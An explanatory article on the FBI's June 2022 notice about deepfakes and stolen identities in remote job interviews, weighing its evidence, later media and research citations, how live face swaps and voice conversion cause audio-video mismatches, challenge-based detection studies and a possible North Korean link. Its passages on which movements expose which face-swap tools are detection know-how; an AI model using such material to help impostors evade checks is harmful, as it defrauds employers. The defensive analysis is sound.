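# The FBI's June 2022 warning on deepfakes and stolen identities in remote job interviews

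## What did the FBI warn of in June 2022, and how was the warning received?

On 28 June 2022 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) published *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*, a notice of fewer than 250 words. The FBI reported a rise in complaints about people using deepfakes and other people's personal data to apply for remote technology jobs. A deepfake is video, an image or sound made or altered, usually with AI, to show a person doing or saying something they did not. The FBI calls the personal data personally identifiable information (PII), which includes details such as a name, a birth date or a Social Security number. Later writers have overstated the notice by citing it as evidence that criminals use live deepfakes in job interviews.

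The notice came from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where the FBI has collected reports of online crime from the public and from companies since May 2000. By 2025 IC3 was receiving almost 3,000 complaints a day, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and give each one a single crime type. Some people file twice, and the crime type or loss figure can change during an investigation. A complaint is therefore a report of a suspected crime that may be counted before anyone has checked it.

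When IC3's staff see a pattern, they may publish a public service announcement, which is a notice on the center's website. In a brochure about IC3, the FBI describes these announcements as a way to highlight emerging threats and new trends. IC3 published 37 of them in 2025, on subjects from charity fraud to illegal gambling. Readers learn from an announcement what people have been reporting, but it is not an indictment or a research finding.

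### The claims, one by one

The FBI began by reporting an "increase in complaints" about deepfakes and stolen personally identifiable information in applications for remote and work-at-home jobs. Complaints can increase because a fraud is spreading, but also because more companies interview by video, or because more interviewers have heard of deepfakes and suspect one when a call looks odd. The FBI gave no information that would show which explanation was right.

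The notice then defines deepfakes to include any video, image or recording "convincingly altered and manipulated" to misrepresent what someone did or said. This definition does not require AI, so it is broader than the ordinary use of the term. The word "convincingly" fits poorly with the rest of the notice, since the complaints describe interviews that failed to convince.

The jobs were in information technology, programming, databases and software. Some included access to customers' personally identifiable information, financial data, corporate databases or proprietary information. The FBI did not say that any company had hired one of the applicants or that any applicant had taken data.

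In the notice's best-known passage, the FBI wrote that complainants had reported "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes" in online interviews. Voice spoofing means passing off one voice as another by any method, and the FBI raised deepfakes only as a possibility. The reports described interviews in which the lips and actions of the person on camera did not fully match the speech, and a cough or sneeze sometimes did not match the picture. An interviewer can see and hear these mismatches but can only infer that AI produced them, since a bad connection or a second person talking off camera might look much the same.

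The suspicion in that passage is also only about the voice. The FBI never described a face swap, in which software puts another person's face over the applicant's during the call. The title uses "Deepfakes" without a qualifier, so it is firmer than the paragraph below it, and much of what others later wrote follows the title.

The evidence for stolen identities is better than the evidence for deepfakes. Some people reported that someone had used their identities, and pre-employment background checks showed that some applicants had supplied PII belonging to somebody else. These checks compare an applicant's information with existing records, which is a more reliable basis for a complaint than an impression of someone's lip movements. The FBI described both problems but did not say that the same applicants were behind them. An impostor can apply under a stolen name without altering their face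 or voice in the interview.

At the end of the notice, the FBI asks companies and victims who come across this activity to report it to IC3, along with any IP addresses, email addresses, phone numbers or names they have.

### What the FBI left out

The FBI did not say how many complaints it had received, over what period they had risen, or what losses had resulted. It named no employer, suspect or country and offered no motive. It cited no case in which anyone had examined a recording and confirmed a deepfake. It asked employers to report incidents but gave them no advice on how to screen applicants.

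IC3's later statistics look at first as if they might supply the missing numbers. The report covering 2025 has a crime type called "employment" and, within it, a count of complaints that mention AI:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment complaints | 15,443 | 20,044 | 24,688 |
| Reported losses | $70.2 million | $264.2 million | $362.9 million |
| Employment complaints with the "AI related" label | no label yet | no label yet | 691 |

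But "employment" in this table covers nearly the reverse of the 2022 problem, because the victim is the worker. The FBI defines employment fraud as a case in which a person believes a fake job is legitimate and loses money, or launders money or goods, while doing it. A company that interviewed an impostor does not fit this definition, and because each complaint gets only one crime type, its report could just as well be counted under identity theft, data breach or "other".

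The 691 complaints are also hard to interpret because the AI label means only that the information in a complaint refers to AI somewhere. A job seeker who lost money to a recruiter who used a chatbot to write messages would count the same as a manager who suspected a cloned voice. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved, so its AI counts may be too low. For interviews, the count could be too low or too high, because an interviewer can also suspect AI where there was none.

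Alongside these figures, the FBI explained how AI enters employment fraud by reusing its 2022 sentences almost word for word, including the coughing and sneezing. Nearly four years on, it still wrote "potentially" before "voice deepfakes". It added that the goal "generally appears to be gaining access to private computer networks", and so the complaints did not seem to involve significant dollar losses. Yet in the next sentence it reported almost $13 million in losses from AI-involved employment scams. Most likely, much of that money belonged to cheated job seekers, who have nothing to do with the interviews in question. The report gives no separate figure for deepfake interviews, and there is no earlier data under the AI label for comparison.

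### Earlier FBI notices on synthetic media

The lack of advice was unusual for the FBI. Its February 2022 notice on fraud in virtual meetings, *Business Email Compromise*, gave eight suggestions for protection, including confirming changes in account information through a second channel. That notice already described a simple scheme that could involve deepfakes. A criminal takes over a chief executive's email account and calls employees to an online meeting. There the criminal avoids the difficulty of faking live video by showing a still picture of the executive, with no sound or with "deep fake" audio, and blames a technical fault. The criminal then uses the chat or email to tell them to transfer money.

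The FBI had already sent a broader alert to private companies in March 2021. According to the law firm WilmerHale, the FBI predicted in that alert that malicious actors would "almost certainly" use synthetic content for cyber and foreign influence operations within 12 to 18 months. The FBI also coined the term "business identity compromise" for attacks that use deepfake tools to invent a corporate persona or imitate an existing employee.

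June 2022 falls inside that window, but complaints that mention "potentially voice deepfakes" only weakly confirm the 2021 alert's forecast about synthetic content. The complaints also concern job applicants, whereas the FBI's new term covered invented corporate personas and impersonated staff. WilmerHale's *FBI Warns That Scammers Are Using Deepfakes to Apply for Sensitive Jobs* (2022) therefore overstates the case when it concludes that the new notice "validates" the earlier warnings. The June notice did add a new setting, the hiring interview, where the employer is meeting a stranger and has no familiar face or voice to compare.

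### Press and experts in summer 2022

Reporters mostly kept the FBI's caution, at least below the headline. Vice's *Deepfakes Might Be Used in Remote Job Interviews, FBI Warns* closely paraphrases the warning, saying that people had reported suspicious interviews and "believe they could be deepfakes". The Washington Examiner's *Hackers use deepfakes to apply for remote work and access sensitive data* (2022) states the claim as fact in its headline but uses "might be" in its first sentence. The newspaper added that nobody could tell how common the practice was, "only that it appears to be on the rise", although the rise was strictly in complaints.

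Press coverage still changed some small details of the warning. In SC Media's *FBI warns of deceptive and deepfaked job applicants for remote work*, Joe Uchill distinguished stolen identities from altered media and kept the FBI's "may be" when describing deepfakes. He also noted that the FBI had not linked the notice to its May warning about North Korean IT workers. But he wrote that the video appeared to have been manipulated to conceal the applicant, while the FBI had raised doubts only about the voice. In the Daily Dot's *Cybercriminals are reportedly using deepfakes to apply for remote work jobs*, Thalen wrote that stolen PII allowed criminals to pass background checks. The FBI had reported only that checks exposed applicants, not that any applicants passed them.

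Sam Gregory, program director at the human rights organisation Witness, expressed the sharpest doubt in IT Brew's *FBI warns that cybercriminals might use deepfakes to ace IT job interviews* (2022). He suggested that some claims about deepfakes could be rationalisations for poor security or for "an imposter who fooled someone". He added that a very convincing live visual deepfake was still hard to sustain, though the technology was improving fast. That difficulty is weak evidence against these complaints, which were about voices and unconvincing interviews. His point about rationalisation is stronger, because a company that nearly hired an impostor has some reason to blame advanced technology.

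Giorgio Patrini, founder of the deepfake detection firm Sensity, accepted the warning. He told Thalen that it was worrying "but by no means a surprise", and pointed to a Sensity report from the month before, in which the firm had used deepfakes to get past automated liveness tests. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges use these tests to check that a real customer is in front of the camera. The report is evidence that deepfakes could fool some identity software in 2022, but it does not show that they could fool a human interviewer in a long conversation, let alone what the complainants had seen. Patrini also had a commercial interest in the subject, since his company sells deepfake detection.

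Joseph Blankenship, a research director at the consultancy Forrester, told SC Media that deepfakes would make the headlines, but that applicants who get inside a company with stolen PII might be the more insidious threat. A background check may no longer be enough if an impostor can answer questions about the person whose identity they are using. His reading of the notice has held up well, because the evidence for stolen identities was much better than the evidence for deepfakes.

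### Lawyers, security companies and recruiters

Writers outside the press tended to drop the hedge. WilmerHale told clients that the FBI was warning that fraudsters "are using deepfakes to impersonate job applicants". Its lawyers advised interviewers to watch for distortions around pupils and earlobes and for blurry backgrounds, none of which comes from the FBI's notice. In *Deepfakes Used to Apply for Remote Work Jobs*, written for the security company Bitdefender, Truță (2022) said "the FBI has announced" that "cybercrooks" are using deepfake technology. The headline of Malwarebytes' *Criminals are applying for remote work using deepfake and stolen identities* (2022) is just as firm, though the article opens with an uptick in reports. These companies sell legal advice and security products, which are easier to sell when a threat is confirmed than when it is only suspected. That may not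 be the whole explanation, because the FBI's own title also suggests a confirmed threat.

By contrast, the headline of the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Stolen Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Being Used To Apply For Remote Work* (2022) doesn't mention deepfakes, and most of the article reprints the FBI's text. But the article opens with a quotation from a trade site about "deepfake applicants".

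Recruiters treated the warning as a practical problem. *How technology can help companies tackle job seeker fraud*, published in August 2022 by the human resources association SHRM, begins with a new employee who arrives for work and is not the person who was interviewed. The article presents this as the problem behind the rising complaints, but the FBI had not described such a case, and a stand-in can take an interview for someone else without a deepfake. Jon Hill, who runs a recruiting firm for the energy industry, recommended that candidates keep the camera on, hold a photo ID beside their face, take out earbuds and agree to a recording. An interviewer with doubts could also ask the candidate to stand up or turn away from the camera. These were precautions, and no one in the article describes an employer encountering a deepfake in an interview.

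### Research papers

Within two months, academic papers began to present the complaints as established fact. *DF-Captcha* (2022), an August paper on how to stop fake calls, describes the FBI's notice as a warning that cybercriminals "are using real-time deepfakes to perform interviews" and so gain access to organisations. Frankovits and Mirsky (2023), in *Discussion Paper: The Threat of Real Time Deepfakes*, repeated the claim and added that the criminals' purpose was to secure remote jobs and "gain insider information". The FBI's 2022 notice did not use the term "real-time" or mention a purpose. Both papers argue that live deepfakes are a pressing danger and list the notice among incidents offered as evidence, which is odd because the notice describes no incident.

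By 2025 the notice had become a routine citation. *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection* (Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) cites it as its first reference, to support the general statement that deepfakes threaten the authenticity of digital media. The paper's experiments test whether chatbots can recognise fake still images and do not involve job interviews.

More sceptical research has since appeared, though it does not settle much here. In *The Deepfakes We Missed*, Raza (2026) compared what detection researchers had worked on with the harms that people reported between 2022 and 2026. The dominant harms were sexual imagery made without consent, scam calls with cloned voices, and fraud by emotional manipulation. Fake job applicants were not among them. But Raza's fraud data comes partly from IC3's annual reports, which have no separate category for suspicious job interviews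 reported by companies.

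## How can a live interview be faked, and do the warning signs hold up?

In the 2022 complaints, interviewers reported lip movements that did not match the speech and coughs that did not match the picture. Software that changes an applicant's face or voice could cause this, as could an applicant miming while someone else talks, or a bad connection. These causes produce different faults, so each can be compared with the complaints.

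### Face swaps

*Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024) describes the steps that face-swap software repeats for every frame of video. The software finds the face in the camera picture, marks several dozen points on it, generates a new face to fit those points, and blends the result into the original picture. For a call at 30 frames a second, it must finish a frame every 33 milliseconds.

Most visible errors in a face swap arise when the software generates the new face and blends it into the video. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) lists flicker, faults at the edge of the swapped area, a face that stops resembling the assumed person when the head turns far, and failures when something passes in front of the face.

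That list rightly leaves out lips that don't match the speech. According to *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fake videos for testing detectors, a face swap changes the identity but keeps the head position, expressions and eye movements of the person underneath. If the applicant is really talking, the fake face's mouth should therefore make the right shapes. A timing fault is more likely, because processing delays the picture but not the sound, so the voice arrives slightly early.

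Live face swaps have also improved since 2022, when Sam Gregory called them hard to sustain. In *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies*, Norman and Farid (2025) describe the face swaps of 2019 as glitchy and those of 2025 as "nearly flawless". *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) reports that swaps made during a call still look worse than those made afterwards from a recording.

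### Voice conversion

Voice conversion takes one person's speech and generates the same words in another person's voice (King, 2026, *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*). During a live call, the software can't wait for the end of a sentence, so it converts the sound in short chunks. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (Yasur, Frankovits and colleagues, 2023) puts these chunks at roughly 10 to 1,000 milliseconds and counts a system as real-time if the total delay stays within one second.

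The delay has three parts. In *RT-VC* (2025), the software takes 32 milliseconds to hear a little beyond the sound it is converting, 15 to collect a chunk of audio and 14.4 to process it, for a total of 61.4 milliseconds. Hearing further ahead can make the conversion more accurate, but it adds delay. In *DarkStream* (2025), a system for disguising voices, the delay rises from 84 milliseconds with no look-ahead to 203 with 140 milliseconds of look-ahead. The delay also depends on hardware. *TVTSyn* (2026) reports about 79 milliseconds on a graphics card and 132 on an ordinary processor. These are recent research systems, and the tools of June 2022 may well have been slower.

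If only the voice goes through such software, the sound lags behind the lips. *Relative Timing of Sound and Vision for Broadcasting* (1998), a standard from the UN telecommunications agency (ITU), reports how large a gap viewers notice, based on tests in Japan, Switzerland and Australia. On average, viewers noticed sound that was about 125 milliseconds late or 45 milliseconds early. They found it unacceptable at about 185 milliseconds late or 90 early.

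Suppose that voice conversion delays the sound by 300 milliseconds and doesn't delay the picture. At 30 frames a second, the applicant's mouth would close nine frames (0.3 × 30) before the interviewer heard the end of the word, which is far beyond what the television viewers accepted. A delay of 61 milliseconds is about two frames, and most viewers would miss it. So a slow voice converter could produce the mismatch in the complaints, while a fast one might leave no visible sign. The ITU's figures are only a rough guide to interviews, because its assessors were looking for a fault and an interviewer is mostly listening to the answers. An impostor who changes both face and voice also delays both, so the interviewer sees only the difference between the two delays.

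A cough should lag by the same amount as the speech. It may also sound distorted, because developers train these systems mainly on normal speech and, as Yasur and colleagues explain, the systems struggle to recognise and reproduce other sounds. But the distortion may be small. In *PITCH*, Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024) used software to score how badly recordings had degraded. Converted coughs and whistles scored 38% on average and genuine ones 34%, so an odd-sounding cough is weak evidence of a converted voice.

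### Miming and bad connections

An applicant can also cheat without changing a face or a voice. Altman, a former recruiter, describes on the job-search blog JobMob a Skype interview in which the candidate moved his lips while somebody off camera answered the questions. He compares the result to a badly dubbed film. He says such cheating is not rare, but gives no figures. The Free Press Journal's *Candidate Caught Red-Handed For Lip-Syncing Answers During Online Interview* reports on an old video of a man miming to an automated answer. Both accounts resemble what the FBI's complainants described.

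Miming causes different errors from a delay. The person on camera has to guess the hidden speaker's next word, so their mouth makes wrong shapes as well as late ones, and the size of the error varies from sentence to sentence. If the hidden speaker coughs, the person on camera makes no matching movement.

Sound and picture can also fall out of sync on a genuine call. Video calls process the two separately at each end and send them as separate streams, which the receiving computer has to line up again, according to a chapter from the technical publisher Cisco Press. Webex's *RTP Reception* notes that one stream can fall behind the other, putting speech visibly out of sync. The picture usually degrades first because it needs far more data. *Can You See Me Now?* (2021) tested three services on restricted connections and found that sound quality on Zoom and Google Meet stayed almost constant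 while video quality dropped. On Webex, the video often stalled or disappeared at one megabit per second or less. An interviewer on such a call could hear a candidate cough while the picture was frozen.

In the satellite internet measurements of *Where Does My Call Go?* (2026), large swings in the arrival time of data coincided with lost data and frozen video. If a bad connection causes the mismatch between a candidate's lips and voice, the mismatch should come and go along with other faults like these.

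### Which causes fit the complaints?

The table shows what to expect from each cause acting alone. These predictions are based on how each cause works, and nobody has published a test of them on the 2022 interviews.

| Cause | Lips and speech | A cough |
|---|---|---|
| Face swap | Right shapes; sound may come slightly early | Seen and heard; a hand at the mouth may distort the face |
| Voice conversion | Right shapes; sound late by a fairly steady amount | Late by the same amount; may sound distorted |
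| Hidden speaker | Wrong shapes and irregular timing | Heard with no movement on screen |
| Poor connection | In step at first, then drifting or frozen | May be heard over a frozen picture |

A face swap fits the two warning signs worst, although it is what many people picture when they read the word "deepfake". Voice conversion fits if it caused a long delay. A hidden speaker fits both signs well, and so does a poor connection, which must be far more common than any kind of impostor. The FBI's wording is too vague to choose between these explanations, because lips and speech that "do not completely coordinate" could mean that the lips made the wrong shapes or that they moved at the wrong time.

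The signs could therefore show that sound and picture were out of sync, which was a fair reason to ask the applicant more questions. King also considers such discrepancies useful for detecting fakes. But the signs could not show that anyone had used AI, and an applicant might not be genuine even if the interview ran smoothly. A recording would have helped, since an analyst could check whether the gap between sound and picture stayed constant and whether the picture froze.

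Detection software might not have settled the matter either. Norman and Farid's detector recognised one kind of face swap with 96.6% accuracy, but this fell to 71.6% when they cut the video's data rate to three-quarters of the original. Retraining on compressed video brought accuracy back to 94.9%, but a developer would have to anticipate the compression to do this. King adds that every detector of fake speech will also flag some genuine speech.

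### From noticing flaws to provoking them

An interviewer who waits for a flaw to appear is relying on luck. *DF-Captcha*, the August 2022 paper that cited the FBI's warning, proposed a challenge test instead, in which the interviewer asks the caller to do something easy for a person but hard for the software. It suggests turning the head to a steep angle, pressing on the nose, holding a hand in front of the face, dropping an object or clearing the throat. The paper builds on a provisional patent application from January 2022, so the idea predates the warning.

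The argument for asking a candidate to do something odd is that nobody can easily collect training footage of a person doing everything an interviewer might request. If the software learns one task, the interviewer can choose another. But the first evidence was thin, consisting of screenshots from a live fake built on a single photograph, with no error rates.

A year later, Frankovits and Mirsky called the search for flaws "a losing battle" because they expected near-perfect fakes within years. They recommended challenges, along with checks that don't use the picture, such as finding out where a call comes from. Xie and Luo tried a challenge in which the caller only has to keep still for a few seconds. Their system makes the caller's phone vibrate, which blurs the real parts of the picture differently from the generated face. It was more than 95% accurate with 15 participants and five face-swap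 programs, but it works only on phones.

Challenges, which ask a caller to perform a task, can help detect fake voices, but they can quickly stop working as voice converters improve. Yasur and colleagues reported accuracy of 91% to 100% with challenges, depending on the task, and 71% without them. Mittal and colleagues tested 20 tasks with recordings from 100 people and a newer voice converter, and found that six of the nine tasks from the earlier study no longer worked well.

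Mittal and colleagues measured success by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.56 for ordinary speech, hardly better than guessing, and 0.97 when people cupped a hand over their mouths. The team dropped ten of the 20 tasks because of poor results.

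The FBI recommended a challenge test in July 2025, in guidance for employers about North Korean IT workers. It advised interviewers to ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, because this "may prompt a malfunction in AI generated video". It also suggested asking applicants to leave their background unobscured, and to point the camera out of a window and answer questions about where they are. The FBI preferred that employers meet applicants in person, and suggested these checks for when they couldn't.

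The hand wave is a sensible test for a face swap, but a face swap is the cause that fits the 2022 signs least well. The test would not detect someone who mimes with their own face, changes only their voice, or takes the interview on another person's behalf.

### A test of requested movements

Firc and colleagues, at Brno University of Technology, published the most direct test of such requests in October 2026. Six volunteers recorded 108 live sessions: 36 genuine, 36 using the face-swap tool DeepFaceLive and 36 using another, FaceFusion. Together they impersonated 24 people. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then performed five to nine requested actions in random order. A publicly available detector, which had not been trained on either tool's output, scored how fake the face looked.

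The detector separated fake from genuine sessions with an AUC of 0.878 while people sat still and 0.988 across the requested movements. The movements may not explain all of this large gain. The first figure comes from one short clip and the second from an average over several, and averaging more footage usually makes a score steadier. The study had no equally long period of sitting still for comparison.

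The results for single types of action are more modest:

| AUC by requested action | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changing expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turning or leaning the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covering part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Two actions together | 0.932 | 0.867 |

Turning the head looks like the best simple request, since it scored well against both tools. Covering part of the face scored 0.840 against FaceFusion, lower than the 0.910 for sitting still. This was the only difference in the table whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero. The researchers ran FaceFusion with a feature that leaves objects in front of the face untouched, which may explain the result. They did not repeat the test without it, so they could not confirm this.

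This counts against the FBI's advice but does not refute it. The volunteers covered an eye, the nose or the mouth and held the pose, whereas the FBI suggested a wave. The scores also came from software, and an interviewer might notice different things. Covering the face slowed the fakes down, and response time separated fake from genuine attempts better for this action than for any other. Over all actions, the median time to satisfy the system was 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions, 3.6 with FaceFusion and 4.0 with DeepFaceLive. Few interviewers could judge a half-second difference by eye.

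Firc and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. It covered only two tools and six volunteers, all from one broad ethnic group. The researchers made eight comparisons between types of action and sitting still without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which raises the risk of a chance finding. They excluded sessions that ran out of time and did not record how many there were. The response times include delays from the software and the virtual camera.

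### What the error rates mean for an employer

The full system combined the detector's scores with a check that each person completed the actions in time. It missed 2.8% of the attacks (two of 72) and rejected 11.1% of the genuine sessions (four of 36). Its overall accuracy was 94.4%, but whether that is good enough for hiring depends on how many applicants are fake.

Suppose an employer tests 1,000 applicants and 10 of them use a face swap. The system would flag about 10 fakes. It would also flag 11.1% of the 990 genuine applicants, or about 110 people. Of the roughly 120 people flagged, only one in 12 would be an impostor. If 100 of the 1,000 were fake, the system would flag about 97 fakes and 100 genuine people, so a flag would be right about half the time.

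Four wrongly rejected sessions are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, and the true figure could easily be half or double 11.1%. Even at half of 11.1%, the employer in the first example would flag about 55 genuine applicants alongside its 10 fakes. Rejecting everyone flagged would turn away far more genuine applicants than fakes, so a flag is a reason for a second check, such as a meeting in person.

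## Were the applicants in the 2022 complaints North Korean?

On 16 May 2022, six weeks before the FBI published its deepfake warning, the FBI, the State Department and the Treasury Department published *Guidance on the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers*. These workers take remote technology jobs abroad under false identities and send much of their pay to the North Korean state. The agencies wrote that there were thousands of them, mostly in China and Russia, and that some earned more than $300,000 a year. The two notices came out close together and describe similar applicants, so they are easy to read as one warning.

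### Two notices, six weeks apart

In the May advisory, the agencies described workers who favoured text chat and intermediaries over video calls. The workers won freelance contracts on online platforms, often through other people's accounts, and forged documents by combining a photograph with a real person's details. The agencies did not mention deepfakes, and they advised companies to verify freelancers' identities through video interviews.

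In June, the FBI reported deception in video interviews. It did not mention North Korea or the May advisory, and it did not qualify the advisory's recommendation to interview by video. It asked for reports to go to IC3, whereas in May the agencies had directed companies to their local FBI field offices. A company that already suspected an applicant was North Korean might therefore never have complained to IC3.

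The FBI was willing to name North Korea at the time. Lyngaas reported for CNN in *Here's how North Korean operatives are trying to infiltrate US crypto firms* (2022) that an FBI agent called a San Francisco startup founder in February 2022 and told him that a developer he had hired the previous summer was a North Korean operative. So the FBI probably left North Korea out of the June notice because it either saw no connection in the complaints or could not support one, though it might also have had suspicions that it preferred not to publish. The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive asked the FBI for comment on the June warning and had no answer by the time it published.

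### What officials later wrote about video interviews

In July 2023, a year after the deepfake warning, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence still recommended video interviews as a protection against North Korean workers. Its report, *North Korean Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Revenue Generation*, does not mention deepfakes. According to the report, the workers had adapted since 2022 by finding new ways to obtain fraudulent documents and by contracting work out to people who were not North Korean.

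In October 2023, the American and South Korean governments updated the May 2022 guidance, adding a warning to employers about workers who are unwilling or unable to appear on camera, or whose time, location or appearance is inconsistent when they do. An inconsistent appearance could mean a face swap, but it could also mean that a different person attended the next meeting.

In May 2024, the FBI reported that people in the United States were attending virtual interviews on behalf of North Korean workers. These facilitators also helped the workers buy web services such as AI models, but the FBI did not say what the models were for. The FBI sent companies another bulletin that July. *Beware of Imposters* (2024), a summary of the bulletin by the defence company Lockheed Martin, lists avoiding the camera, but not face-swapping, among the warning signs.

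The FBI first mentioned face swaps in these notices on 23 January 2025, more than two and a half years after the deepfake warning. *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) reported that North Korean workers had been observed using AI and face-swapping technology in video job interviews. It did not specify who had observed this, how often or since when.

Microsoft (2024) reported findings that make it less likely that the workers were widely swapping faces as early as 2022, though they could have done so unnoticed. In October 2024, its analysts found a public collection of the workers' files. The workers had used face-swap software to put their own pictures on stolen documents and to make more professional-looking photographs for their résumés. They were also experimenting with voice changers. Microsoft had not seen them combine AI voice and video, and warned that doing so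 might one day let them take interviews without stand-ins. In *Jasper Sleet*, a later report, Microsoft says it has observed the workers using AI since 2024. However, one company sees only part of the scheme, and not having seen voice and video combined does not rule out a face swap used without a changed voice.

### Which 2022 notice does the government cite?

The FBI's May 2024 notice ends by referring to public advisories on North Korean IT workers from "2022 and 2023" without giving their titles. The Spanish version, *La República Popular Democrática de Corea se aprovecha de personas* (2024), includes the links, and the 2022 link leads to the May 2022 advisory on the Treasury's website, not to the June deepfake warning.

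The Justice Department was more explicit in January 2025, when *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted* listed the guidance on North Korean IT workers. The list included the notices of May 2022, October 2023 and May 2024 and a new FBI notice issued that day, but not the June 2022 warning. The new FBI notice refers only to advisories about North Korean workers, as does the FBI's July 2025 guidance recommending the hand wave.

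The omission is most striking in the January 2025 notice, where the FBI reported face swaps in job interviews without citing its June 2022 notice on deepfakes in them. But these are lists of guidance on North Korea, and the FBI might leave out a notice that never mentions the country even if it thought some of the applicants were North Korean.

Better evidence comes from *Contextualizing Deepfake Threats to Organizations*, which the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in September 2023. It cites the June warning as the source for its statement that "malicious actors" had reportedly used synthetic audio and video in online interviews in 2022. That goes further than the warning, in which the FBI raised the possibility of deepfakes only for the voice. The agencies did not name a country. They also wrote that, apart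 from fake social media profiles and deceptive messages or calls, there was "limited evidence" of state-sponsored actors using sophisticated deepfakes.

It would have been odd for the FBI to put its name to that statement if it had already concluded that the applicants worked for North Korea. But a cheap voice changer might not count as sophisticated, and the agencies may have known more than they published. None of these official documents connects the June warning to North Korea.

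### The case for a link

The jobs in the June notice closely match those the agencies listed in May as usual for North Korean workers, including database development, web and mobile applications and general IT support. Both notices also mention stolen identities, and a background check could have exposed a North Korean worker who used one.

North Korean workers were also active in the United States at the time. The scheme in the January 2025 indictment allegedly ran from 2018 to 2024 and used stolen American identities. *North Korean fraudsters suspected of copying people's LinkedIn and Indeed profiles* (Taylor, 2022) reported on 1 August 2022 that the security firm Mandiant had found suspected North Koreans applying to American cryptocurrency companies with plagiarised résumés. Some suspects had already found freelance work.

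These similarities are weaker evidence than they look. Any impostor who wants to be hired without meeting the employer will apply for remote jobs, many of which are in technology, and will need personal details that might pass a background check. A similarity points towards North Korea only if it is more common among North Korean applicants than among other impostors, and nobody has shown that for any of these.

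The face swaps reported in 2025 are a more specific similarity to the 2022 complaints, but a face swap explains the mismatched speech and coughs less well than the other possible causes do.

A stand-in would explain the warning signs better. In May 2022, the agencies wrote that North Korean managers hired outsiders to deal with customers in situations that might expose a worker. In 2023, Information Age's *FBI warns of North Korean spies posing as IT workers* reported that the workers paid or tricked other people into sitting in on job interviews. If one of these people mimed on camera while a North Korean programmer answered the technical questions out of view, that would produce both warning signs. It would also explain how workers who avoided video calls could be behind complaints about video interviews, and it would mean that no deepfake was involved. But this is conjecture, since the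 agencies did not describe any miming.

### The case against

The best-documented interview from that spring fits the May advisory but not the June complaints. Jonathan Wu, who worked at the cryptocurrency company Aztec, told Lyngaas about a video call in April 2022 with a candidate who called himself Bobby Sierra. The candidate spoke halting English, and Wu could hear other people in the room speaking a mix of Korean and English. Wu came to suspect that the candidate was North Korean. But the candidate kept his camera off, so Wu could not have seen the mismatched lip movements described in the June complaints.

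Some workers also had little reason to disguise their faces. According to the May advisory, they often claimed to be South Korean, Chinese or Japanese. The developer in San Francisco had claimed to be Chinese and passed several rounds of interviews, although Lyngaas does not say whether these were on video. A face swap is more useful to a worker using the identity of someone who looks very different.

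The complaints probably began before the May advisory, though the FBI gave no dates. Employers who followed the advisory would have asked for more video interviews, which could have driven North Korean workers onto video. But for this to explain the complaints, employers would have had to change their practice, workers to respond, and enough interviewers to complain for the FBI to notice a rise, all within six weeks.

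The applicants' apparent motive also suggests they were not North Korean, because the June notice fits data thieves better than people working for wages. The FBI highlighted jobs with access to sensitive data in that notice, and later wrote that the applicants generally seemed to be after access to private networks. WilmerHale had also read the notice as describing a possible route to company networks and data. In May 2022, by contrast, the agencies described North Korean workers who normally did ordinary IT work for the money, though some had used their access to help North Korean hackers. The difference had narrowed by January 2025, when the FBI reported that North Korean workers were stealing companies' code and demanding ransoms for it.

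Other governments are also interested in company data. Uchill wrote in SC Media that China had placed agents inside firms to steal intellectual property, although those agents worked in offices and did not use stolen identities.

Some applicants may have wanted only the job. A person who expects to fail a technical interview can have someone better qualified answer the questions, as the lip-syncing candidate in Altman's story did. They do not need a stolen identity to do this, and the FBI did not link the mismatched voices to the stolen identities. The complaints could therefore have come from several unrelated kinds of fraud.

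### Who connected the warning with North Korea?

Journalists mostly made the connection by mentioning the two notices together. In its report on the June warning, Cybersecurity Dive said the government had warned about false identities among IT workers before, and then summarised the May advisory. That is accurate, but it is not evidence that the same people were involved.

TechCrunch's *North Korean hackers have stolen billions in crypto by posing as VCs* (2024) further blurs the distinction between the 2022 applicants and North Korean IT workers. In a passage on those workers, between the sanctions against them and the prosecutions of their American helpers, it reports that the FBI had warned that "malicious actors" were frequently using deepfakes to get technology jobs. This is almost certainly the June 2022 warning, because the FBI had not yet published its notice on North Korean face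 swaps. Most readers would take the malicious actors to be North Koreans, but the passage offers no evidence that they were. The article also added the word "frequently", since the FBI had given no figures.

The reporters Lyngaas and Taylor, who investigated North Korean applicants in the summer of 2022, both cited the May advisory but did not mention deepfakes or the June warning. Lyngaas spoke to a Treasury official, to Mandiant and to a former FBI analyst who had specialised in North Korea.

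Some of the 2022 complaints quite plausibly involved North Koreans. Thousands of North Korean workers were looking for such jobs, some under stolen identities, and they would appear among IC3's complaints if even a few suspicious employers reported them. But saying that the warning was about North Koreans means claiming that they accounted for most of the complaints, or that the FBI had them in mind when it wrote the notice. Nobody has published evidence for either claim.

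In January 2025, the FBI wrote that North Korean workers had reused phone numbers and email addresses on several résumés. If the 2022 complaints include the contact details the FBI asked for, investigators may be able to find out more by comparing them with accounts they have since traced to North Korea. The FBI has not published such a comparison.

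## What part do deepfakes play in the North Korean scheme?

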